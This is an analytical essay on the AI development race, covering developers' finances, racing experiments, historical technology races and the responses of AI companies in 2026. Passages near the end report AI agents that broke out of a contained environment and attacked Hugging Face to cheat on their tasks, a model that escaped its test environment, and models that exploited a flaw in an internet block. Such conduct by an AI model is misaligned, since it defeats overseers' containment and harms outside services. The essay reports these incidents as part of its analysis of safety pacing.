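A company whose revenue covers its costs has no exit belief, so the accounts of AI companies are relevant here. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of that computing went to research and less than a third to serving customers.

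In the third quarter, Anthropic's costs slightly exceeded its revenue, while OpenAI was much further from covering its costs. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, gives OpenAI's quarterly operating loss as $13.5 billion, and Huxiu's comparison of the two companies implies OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion. The last row of the table applies each company's ratio of revenue to operating costs to the exit rule, with D at zero.

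| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Revenue as a share of operating costs | 97% | About 43% |
| Years until exit in the example | 14 | 7 |

The years illustrate how much the difference in revenue could matter, but they are not forecasts, because λ and V are invented. Anthropic may already earn enough that pessimism could not drive it out of the race. Its costs included a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, which is unrelated to research. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, and m would exceed c.

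Only revenue that a developer would lose by quitting belongs in m. A company that stopped research but went on selling its existing models would keep some income and save most of its computing bill, which could make quitting attractive. That income might not last long. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old. Some of those customers would have stayed with an older model if Anthropic had released nothing newer, but competitors would have offered them better models.

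Interim revenue also depends on a developer's position in the race, as OpenAI's stalled growth after GPT-6.2 suggests. A developer that falls behind loses income as well as its chance of the final prize, so it has another reason to sprint while the race is close. If the sprint fails, its lower income raises its exit belief. Product sales could therefore intensify the race among leaders and lead developers that fall behind to quit sooner.

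A profitable developer might keep improving its models for customers even if it does not believe in runaway self-improvement. If the threshold for runaway self-improvement exists, the developer could still reach it. Its doubts would then do little to prevent a takeoff, because its spending on better models would not depend on expecting one.

### Whether investors would keep paying

A developer that loses money can stay in the race only as long as someone funds it, and investors may have a different exit belief. Suppose investors care about the prize but not about who would hold power if a rival won. Their D is zero, so in the example they would stop paying after 5.5 years, while a developer with a D of 1,000 would want to continue for 7.1 years. The developer would need savings of about 32 to cover its research costs for the remaining 1.6 years.

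OpenAI seems the more exposed of the two companies. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI is on course to burn another $40 billion in 2027. Huxiu reports that the company cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by early November. Even the full $20 billion would last about six months at the 2027 rate.

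Investors' doubts about OpenAI appear to concern its sales, not whether self-improvement is possible. This makes a developer's exit from the race depend less on its failure to achieve a breakthrough than the economic models assume. A developer could keep raising money after years without a takeoff if its sales were strong, or run out of money while still optimistic about the breakthrough if they were weak.

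Anthropic has more room to ignore its investors. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its share sale in November. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for that sale, a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A separate trust can elect a majority of the directors. Other shareholders can make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by selling their shares, but they cannot outvote the founders to end the research. That $146.6 billion would not protect Anthropic indefinitely, since its spending commitments are about six times as large.

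The company also has an incentive to persuade investors that dropping out would be costly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement and that it expects to lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. Investors who accept that argument expect their shares to lose value if the company comes second, so they would keep funding it for longer than the example suggests. Limited liability caps their loss at the amount they invested, but there is no such cap for founders who fear what a rival would do with runaway AI.

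### Which way each assumption pushes

The table gives the effect of each assumption on racing intensity when developers do not know how near the breakthrough is.

| Assumption | Effect on racing intensity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The winner keeps nearly everything | Raises it | Any month that might be decisive is worth a sprint |
| The winner and loser share the prize | Lowers it | Being ahead in any one month is worth too little |
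| Losing is costly and the rival will never stop | Raises it | A developer can escape the loss only by winning |
| Losing is costly but quitting would probably stop the rival | Lowers it | Quitting is the better way to avoid the loss |
| Developers that quit still share the winner's gains | Lowers it | They can benefit without paying for research |
| Followers catch up quickly before the threshold | Raises it | Rivals stay near parity |
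| Followers catch up quickly after the threshold | Lowers it | Being first brings only a short advantage |
| Returning is very costly and good news may come | Raises it | Quitting gives up the chance to profit from the news |
| Contracts require payment even after quitting | Raises it | Quitting saves less money |
| Interim revenue covers research costs | Raises it | Pessimism no longer gives a reason to quit |
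| Investors stop funding a developer that makes losses | Lowers it | The developer runs out of money before it wants to quit |

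## Experiments and past technology races

The models disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how competitors respond to falling behind, to failure and to danger. Researchers have observed responses to all three in laboratories and in industry, but they have rarely varied how much the competitors knew about where or when the race would end.

### A race with an unknown last round

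In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

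An unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more than a safe one, whatever the rival did, but it increased the risk of a setback that wiped out all the player's earnings. Only players who won or tied faced this risk, which rose with their share of unsafe moves to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 90% maximum, one unsafe move in a nine-round race carried a 10% risk. If the rival always played safe, that move would win the race and raise the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

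Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected each person's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play. But unsafe play was equally common at 60% and 90%, and taste for risk made no significant difference. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%. Unsafe play was somewhat more common in that group in a direct comparison, but the difference was not significant in the regressions.

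Fernández Domingos and Han then explored what did predict unsafe play, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rival's moves. When a player had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by 1.8 to 1.9, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. People who opened with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

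The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in a regression that controlled for the player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant in one that did not (p = 0.113). In two simpler regressions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe. In another regression, which allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, even the response to the rival's last move shrank to a factor of 1.3 and narrowly missed significance.

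The rules may also have encouraged trailing players to take risks. Losers faced no setback, so a player who expected to lose could safely collect an extra 1.4 points a round. An AI developer that falls behind has no such protection if its carelessness causes a disaster.

Every pair faced the same uncertainty about when the last round would come, so the experiment provides evidence about the fear of falling behind but not about the effect of uncertainty. Testing that effect would require a comparison group that knew in advance when its races would end.

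### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026). The table compares the models with the people in the original experiment.

| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Best predictor of an unsafe move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
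| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move and the gap both matter |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

People varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted play in the first five rounds into eleven common patterns, and people showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two. It played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, whereas people played almost the same way at 60% as at 90%. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but about half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

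Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from very cautious to risk-loving raised the models' unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' own taste for risk, by contrast, had almost no relation to how they played.

In races with three to five competitors, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt included a risk-loving executive, it made them 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it was leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal is a selection effect. Unsafe moves are faster, so a player that favours them is more likely to be in the lead. The same effect makes it hard to tell from the human data whether being behind causes people to take risks.

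It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Simulated races between language models are therefore a poor guide to how people running AI companies would behave. These races, like the human ones, also all had the same uncertain ending.

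### Paying for progress

In patent race experiments, players buy progress with money instead of taking risks for it. The economist Daniel Zizzo's laboratory test of Harris and Vickers's theory gave it only limited support. Tied players invested more as they neared the finish, but this may have been part of a general tendency to invest more after making progress. The size of the gap between players mostly did not affect investment in the way the theory predicted, and followers did not cut back as the gap widened.

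A more recent experiment fits the theory better. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players raced with complete information and no fixed last round. They invested most when they were level, less when ahead, and least when behind. They also invested more if they had gained knowledge from their rival in the previous round.

Together, these results suggest that a competitor who falls behind may spend less but take more risks. The risk-taking fits Liu's model, in which followers gamble. The comparison is loose, since the experiments had different rules and the evidence on risk-taking is fragile. If the pattern holds for AI, a lagging developer's budget would be a poor measure of how hard it is racing, because the developer might become less cautious while cutting its spending.

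### Disaster at an unknown level

Experiments on climate change come closer to isolating the effect of uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, widened the range of possible thresholds for a disaster while keeping the average the same. The 500 participants were students who played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to 20 chips to prevent the disaster. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each group member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15.

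The threshold was either exactly 150 chips or equally likely to be anywhere in a range centred on 150. Players knew the range and made non-binding pledges before contributing. A group could guarantee its safety by contributing enough to reach the top of the range.

Suppose a group is about to do that, and one player considers withholding a €1 chip. The player would save €0.95 after losing the chip's small return. If the threshold is between 145 and 155, one missing chip raises the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which costs the player €1.50 on average, so the player does better by contributing. If the range is 140 to 160, the chance rises by only five points, which costs €0.75 on average, so the player does better by withholding. The gain and the loss are equal when the range is 15.8 chips wide.

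| Threshold | Expected loss from withholding a chip | Outcome for the ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.00 | Eight avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | Four were safe, six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | None avoided disaster | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | None avoided disaster | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | One had a 7% chance | 18% |

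Restraint collapsed almost exactly where predicted. This is the best laboratory evidence that widening the range of possible disaster levels, without changing the average, can make competitors less careful. Fudenberg and Koh's calculation for a single firm agrees with this result: the firm stopped short of a narrow range but advanced into a wide one. The fall in kept promises is also relevant to AI developers considering an agreement to slow down, since they would be promising restraint without knowing where the danger begins.

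Unlike competitors in an AI race, players in the game chose only once, so they could not become more or less worried as they advanced without a disaster. They also had no rival to beat, and carelessness only saved them money. A prize for getting ahead would have made restraint even harder.

Uncertainty does not always weaken restraint. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell ran a ten-round threshold game with 750 people in groups of five. Each player started with 40 tokens and lost 90% of their remaining tokens if the group's contributions missed the threshold. When the average threshold was 100 tokens, groups contributed about as much with a range of 50 to 150 as with a threshold of exactly 100. When the average was 150, a range of 100 to 200 significantly reduced contributions. Reaching the average took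 half of a group's tokens in the first case and three-quarters in the second, so uncertainty may weaken restraint more when restraint requires a larger sacrifice.

Some groups began with the range of 50 to 150 and learned halfway through that the threshold was much higher, either between 135 and 165 or between 145 and 155. In the climate setting, a higher threshold means the danger is closer and takes more effort to avoid. These groups contributed far more than groups that received no warning, but not significantly more than groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start. A group that had contributed 60 tokens by the halfway point would have needed to contribute 90 of the 100 it could still give to reach 150. AI developers could face the same difficulty if evidence of danger arrived after they had used up most of the time for safety work.

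Better forecasts might also have to be very precise to help. In an earlier experiment, Hurlstone and colleagues kept the average threshold the same and narrowed the range of possible thresholds halfway through the game. Narrowing it by 90% more than doubled the probability of avoiding disaster, but narrowing it by 70% had no effect. Measurements of AI progress are far too imprecise to locate a dangerous level of capability that closely.

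Uncertainty may also bias people's estimates. According to *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015), earlier experiments found that the less sure people are about the size of a shared resource, the more they overestimate it and the more they take. One explanation is that they associate a wider range with a higher average. A developer that made this mistake would think it could go further before a disaster than its evidence implied. In the models above, competitors calculate averages correctly, so they don't make this mistake.

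In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020), groups had to reach a target to avoid a tipping point, and some did not know the deadline. This uncertainty led players to reciprocate more and polarised their behaviour. Among AI developers, stronger reciprocity could help to sustain pacing if everyone began cautiously, or spread recklessness if one developer began to cut corners. But the players were trying to prevent a shared loss, not to win a prize at one another's expense.

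### Drug discovery

The pharmaceutical industry is a common textbook example of a research race. In *Racing to Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson tested the idea with confidential records from ten large drug companies, which together did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The records covered 20 years of spending on narrowly defined programmes, such as one type of blood-pressure drug. Cockburn describes the study in *Risk and Return* (1999), a volume from Britain's Office of Health Economics.

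If the companies were racing, a scientific breakthrough should have set off a rush of spending, and each company should have spent more when its rivals did. Cockburn and Henderson looked for breakthroughs among the 100 most cited life-science papers of each year. They found that a programme's budget depended almost entirely on its budget the year before. After they accounted for events that affected every company, spending was at most weakly correlated across companies.

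They also found that a company whose competitors were 10% more productive than average, measured by important patents per dollar, was itself about 2% more productive. They had expected the opposite in a winner-take-all race, because a rival's success would leave less for others to discover. Companies seem to have learned more from their rivals' discoveries than they lost to them.

Drug discovery is at least as uncertain as AI research, so these findings suggest that uncertainty alone does not make companies chase one another. But the prizes were different, because a drug company that came second could still make money. At least twelve similar blood-pressure drugs of one type reached the market. In the models above, sharing the prize like this reduces the incentive to sprint.

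Cockburn warns against reading too much into the lack of correlation between companies' spending. In theory, a large enough head start discourages rivals from competing at all, and then their spending would not move together either. The study covered only drug discovery, not the costlier clinical trials that follow.

### Learning from a rival's failed trial

Clinical trials provide a better test of whether failure discourages competitors. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed more than 10,000 drug projects in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works in patients. Companies normally announce when they abandon a drug, so Krieger could see what their competitors did next.

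A competitor's failure leaves more of the market for everyone else, but it is bad news if it suggests that the underlying science is wrong. Krieger separated the two effects by comparing drugs that treated the same disease with drugs that worked through the same biological mechanism.

In a typical quarter, companies abandoned 1.2% of projects. The rate more than doubled in the two quarters after a competing drug with the same mechanism for the same disease failed. It rose by 18% if the failed drug had the same mechanism but was for a different disease, and did not change significantly if the drug was for the same disease but had a different mechanism. Companies did not abandon projects unusually often in the months before the failures were announced, which suggests that they were reacting to the news rather than running into the same problem independently.

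One example involved IDO inhibitors, a type of cancer drug. After Incyte announced in 2018 that its drug had failed, NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO inhibitor, citing a competitor's failure. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of a similar drug that it had acquired in a $1.25 billion takeover.

These reactions are strong evidence for the mechanism in Choi's model and its successors, in which one competitor's failure makes the others pessimistic and they leave. Krieger estimates that without learning from competitors' failures, companies would have kept phase II projects going 3.7% longer in total, and that this learning redirected more than $2 billion of research spending. Companies with projects in final-stage trials reacted less to competitors' news, as expected, since they already had good evidence of their own.

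The prospect of learning from others may also draw companies into a race. Krieger's results suggest that companies were more willing to test risky drugs when more competitors were working on the same mechanism. They could learn from a competitor's failure when to stop, which made it cheaper to try a risky drug. Uncertainty could therefore increase the number of competitors at the start even though it shortens the time each one stays.

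AI developers learn much less from one another's failures than drug developers do. They can keep an unsuccessful training run secret. And if a rival has not achieved runaway self-improvement, that is not evidence against it in the way that a failed trial is evidence against a drug, because a developer can always suppose that the threshold is a little further on. Krieger's evidence applies best to particular research methods, which developers can drop without leaving the race.

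### Disk drives

The disk drive industry looks more like a race. Its products improved quickly, and companies often overtook one another. The economist Josh Lerner found that companies just behind the technological leader were more likely to innovate than the leader. This is evidence for the idea that a close follower tries to catch up, and against the models in which the leader works hardest. Companies further behind did not disappear as quickly as winner-take-all theories predict.

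Fear of being overtaken did not always make companies move early. Igami (2011), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch hard disk drives, using data from 1981 to 1998. Established manufacturers had strong reasons to preempt newcomers and could develop the new drives at lower cost, but they still tended to introduce them later than newcomers did. Igami estimates that at least 51% of this delay arose because the new drives would take sales from the manufacturers' existing ones.

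Existing sales can therefore slow a company down, whereas under the exit rule, interim revenue keeps a developer in the race. The slowing effect is probably weak for a company like Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from recent models and has little to gain from protecting old ones.

The disk drive industry is a poor analogy for a race to an unknown threshold. Its engineers and managers shared a technology roadmap, so they had a good idea of what the next generation of drives would be, and no single generation gave its maker a permanent lead. The industry's history is mainly useful as evidence of how companies behave when they are close together in a race and know roughly what comes next.

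### The race for the atomic bomb

During the Second World War, the Allies and Germany each worked on an atomic bomb without knowing how far the other had got. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and physicists who had fled to Britain and the United States feared that Germany would be first to build a weapon from it. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. The American effort that followed, the Manhattan Project, cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people. Many of its scientists thought for years that Germany might be ahead.

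Germany had never begun a programme on that scale. In 1942 its officials concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept the research small. The scientists who continued it generally believed they were ahead of the Allies. Ten of them were in British custody in August 1945 when they heard that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and several at first refused to believe it.

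Both opposing mechanisms therefore operated in the same race. The Allies could not rule out that Germany was close, and they acted on that possibility because losing would have been catastrophic. German officials doubted that anyone could build a bomb in time, and Allied secrecy kept them from learning otherwise. If they had known in 1943 how much the United States was spending, they might have concluded that a bomb was more feasible than they thought, as the discouraged follower in Choi's model does after hearing of a rival's success.

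In late 1944, investigators following the Allied armies found German scientific papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and used two against Japan in August.

Fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first started the Manhattan Project, but the project no longer depended on that fear by the time the Allies learned that Germany was far behind. They had already built most of the factories they needed, they were close to success, and they were still at war with Japan. An AI developer that discovered late in a race that its rivals were weak might likewise have already spent most of the money it needed to finish, and have other reasons to continue.

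The wartime race to build an atomic bomb resembles the race to self-improving AI in that competitors doubted the goal was feasible, hid their progress and expected the winner to gain a decisive advantage. But the physicists could calculate roughly how much uranium or plutonium they needed, and they refined the figure as they measured the materials. Nobody can yet make a similar calculation for the self-improvement threshold. The wartime race is therefore better evidence of how competitors behave when they don't know how far a rival has got than when they don't know how far away the goal is.

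## What AI developers' conduct shows

Since the start of 2025, AI companies have had to respond to a cheap and capable model from a little-known rival, a flagship release that disappointed its users, and AI agents that escaped their developer's control. Their responses are evidence of how hard they are racing only where models of the race predict different behaviour and no other explanation fits equally well.

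### What would tell the predictions apart

The cleanest test of uncertainty's effect would be how a developer responds to news that makes it less sure when runaway self-improvement will begin but doesn't change its median estimate. Suppose a developer's median estimate is two years from now, and it is 80% sure the start will come in 18 to 30 months. It then learns something that widens that range to between six months and four years without moving the median. Uncertainty has made the developer race harder if it responds by moving chips from customers to research or shortening its safety tests, and has slowed it if it postpones a large training run until it knows more.

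Developers do not publish forecasts in this detail. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. This warning includes an early date but no middle or late one, so readers cannot tell whether Pachocki had become less certain or expected the breakthroughs sooner.

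Responses to other kinds of news are easier to observe.

| News | Prediction if fear of lagging dominates | Prediction if pessimism dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Disappointing results | No cuts | Cuts, and eventually exit |
| A rival's breakthrough | Faster work if the rival is close, a gamble or surrender if it is far ahead | Faster work by developers that had begun to doubt |
| A narrowing lead | More effort and less caution | Little change |

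A rival's breakthrough does little to distinguish the two mechanisms, because both can make a developer speed up. Disappointing results are more useful, but the absence of cuts is only weak evidence of fear, since a developer whose products pay for its research would carry on even if it had grown pessimistic. Suppose a developer has a 95% chance of avoiding cuts if it fears lagging, and an 80% chance if it is pessimistic but has good revenue. If the two explanations start out equally likely, the probability of fear rises to 54% after no cut and falls to 20% after a cut. With these invented figures, about eight episodes without a cut would balance one episode with a cut.

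### Measuring effort

The share of computing power that goes to research, taken together with the total, is the closest public counterpart to effort in the models. If a company doubles its computing power while the research share falls from 60% to 50%, its research computing still rises by two-thirds. Anthropic's filing for its share sale disclosed that research took most of its computing, but one figure is not enough to tell how the split responds to news.

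Spending commitments are easier to follow because suppliers and listed companies disclose them, but they lag behind changes in developers' beliefs. A contract for chips that arrive in 12 to 18 months reflects what a developer believed when it signed.

The time between releases is an unreliable measure of how fast a company is working, since the company may speed up its research while withholding its best models, or release small updates more often without doing more research. Time spent on safety testing measures caution more directly, but it must be compared with the pace of progress. A company that always tests for four weeks before each release becomes less careful, in effect, if its models start gaining twice as much ability between releases.

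All four measures also change for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. Rising revenue and cheap capital fund more research whatever a developer believes about self-improvement. A shortage of chips can force a slowdown, and a developer may also slow down only because it has come to see its models as more dangerous.

### DeepSeek, GPT-5 and Gemini 3

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek said the final training run for the underlying model cost only about $6 million. Investors concluded that AI might need fewer chips than they had thought, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

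The leading American companies did not cut back. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring some releases forward. Four days after R1 appeared, Meta announced capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025, up from about $39 billion the year before. In early February, Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced $75 billion, up from about $53 billion.

The companies had probably planned most of this before they had heard of R1. Altman said on 17 January that o3-mini, OpenAI's next small reasoning model, was about two weeks away, and it came out roughly on schedule on 31 January. R1 also showed both that a follower was close, which gives a leader reason to speed up, and that a given level of ability costs less to reach, which would justify more research even without a rival. The episode suggests that leaders do not reduce their efforts when a follower catches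 up, but it does not show that they kept going out of fear.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a better test of pessimism's effect because many people had expected a leap and did not get one. OpenAI's spending commitments kept growing after the release. In September, news emerged that it would buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, and by November Altman put its total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

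The timing again weakens the evidence, because OpenAI and Oracle had announced the expansion behind their contract in July, before GPT-5's release. Forecasters also had less reason than users to be disappointed by GPT-5, since METR measured its time horizon at a little over two hours, close to the existing trend. OpenAI's researchers may therefore have had no reason to grow pessimistic. OpenAI could also raise money easily, because ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users and Nvidia said in September that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in the company.

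OpenAI may later have cut its planned spending on computing. CNBC reported in February 2026 that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of such spending by 2030. This total and the earlier one cover different periods, so the plans may not have shrunk by the full difference between them. Doubts about revenue would explain a reduction at least as well as doubts about self-improvement.

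OpenAI's reaction to Google in late 2025 looks more like that of a racer nearly level with its rival. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, and it beat OpenAI's models on many tests. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to put off work on advertising and shopping agents so they could improve ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 came out ten days later, 29 days after GPT-5.1. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had been 97 days.

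Harris and Vickers's theory predicts roughly this response when a lead disappears. But OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 had been in development for months. The company was also defending its position with customers, which it would have wanted to do even if runaway self-improvement were impossible. And it moved people from one project to another, so total effort may not have risen.

All of these companies stayed in the race, so looking only at them makes exits seem rarer than they are. In 2024, for example, Inflection AI and Adept gave up competing to build the most advanced models.

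### A model held back

A developer can slow its releases without slowing its research. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which it could have sold widely, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's own researchers could still use the model, and with fewer customers to serve, the company might even have had more computing power left for research.

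To find out whether the announcement made rivals speed up, researchers would have to compare the rivals' release and training schedules from before April with what they did afterwards. A rival that released a similar model soon after the announcement might have been about to do so anyway.

### When the date and the danger both changed

In September 2026 OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined research tasks, and Anthropic published its estimate of Claude's share of its research. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) notes that some companies count any use of AI to improve models as recursive self-improvement, while others count only fully autonomous improvement. Two companies could therefore publish similar claims without either learning much about which was ahead.

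When news came that automated research was advancing, the heads of the leading companies asked for a slowdown, although fear of lagging alone should have made them speed up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for wanting one. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a contained environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better behaved swarm could take over much of the internet.

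The first reason makes runaway self-improvement seem nearer, and the second makes it seem more dangerous, but neither changes how uncertain its date is. The September episode is therefore strong evidence that developers' leaders respond to danger, at least in what they say, but almost no evidence of how they respond to uncertainty about the date.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had already paused training of its most advanced models in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, reports that the company also slowed the release of new models.

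OpenAI stopped training again in September, when experimental models exploited a flaw in a block on internet access to reach outside services. The suspension lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

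These are the clearest cases of a leading developer giving up speed without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for GPT-6 Astra was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. If OpenAI could use idle training chips to serve customers, it gave up less by pausing than it would have at another time. The September pause was also shorter than the gap between most releases.

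OpenAI tightened its security, resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). Rivals may have found out earlier, but even a three-week delay is short compared with the delays of months or years that pacing could survive in Fudenberg and Koh's example. But a developer that wanted to cheat would not announce that it had resumed, so rivals would probably take at least this long to find out.

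### Who asked to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. By 9 September, OpenAI itself was asking for someone to slow the race, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Around then, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, and within a day Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI had backed a slowdown.

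Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic, the company calling for restraint, was winning. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reported two profitable quarters in a row. A leader has a reason to want a slowdown that preserves its lead, so its support for one is weak evidence that it would be willing to lose ground. This objection applies less to the companies behind the leader. A follower that agrees to slow down gives up its chance to catch up, unless it expects the agreement to fail or thinks the leader would otherwise pull further ahead.

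The White House technology adviser David Sacks replied that the leading companies were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Each company can slow its own training, but it would still have to worry about the others. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, who studies technology and national security, compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither company will slow down alone without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

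In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a company would keep racing even if it were certain that its rival had slowed down. Only penalties or a long relationship with the rival could change that. If a company would rather slow down whenever its rival does, as in the part of Fudenberg and Koh's model where both racing and pacing are stable, trustworthy information that the rival has slowed down could be enough to make it do the same. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's later delay suggest that the companies are not in a strict prisoner's dilemma when a few weeks of progress are at stake, but they don't show what either company would do if a year were at stake.

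The September calls had a financial cost. Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale because of safety concerns, and AI stocks fell in the following days. But OpenAI might also have struggled to get a good price for its shares in a falling market, so the delay isn't clear evidence of restraint.

### Fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and the pace of AI progress. Under the speed limit, a much more capable model could not help build its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training. Anthropic would adopt a 14-day wait immediately.

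The effect of a wait depends on how quickly each new model follows the last. The table shows the time added per generation if work on the next model could not begin until the wait ended.

| Time between models without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 8% | 33% | 50% |
| 90 days | 16% | 67% | 100% |
| 30 days | 47% | 200% | 300% |

These are upper limits, because researchers would keep working with older models during the wait. But they illustrate why a fixed wait could matter more as self-improvement speeds up, just as a fixed delay does in Li and colleagues' model.

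BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) takes the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of investor pressure to keep up. Fear of rivals would produce the same gap. A company that thinks 60 days is right for everyone but adopts 14 on its own behaves as if slowing down alone would put it at a disadvantage. Amodei did not rule out lengthening Anthropic's wait later.

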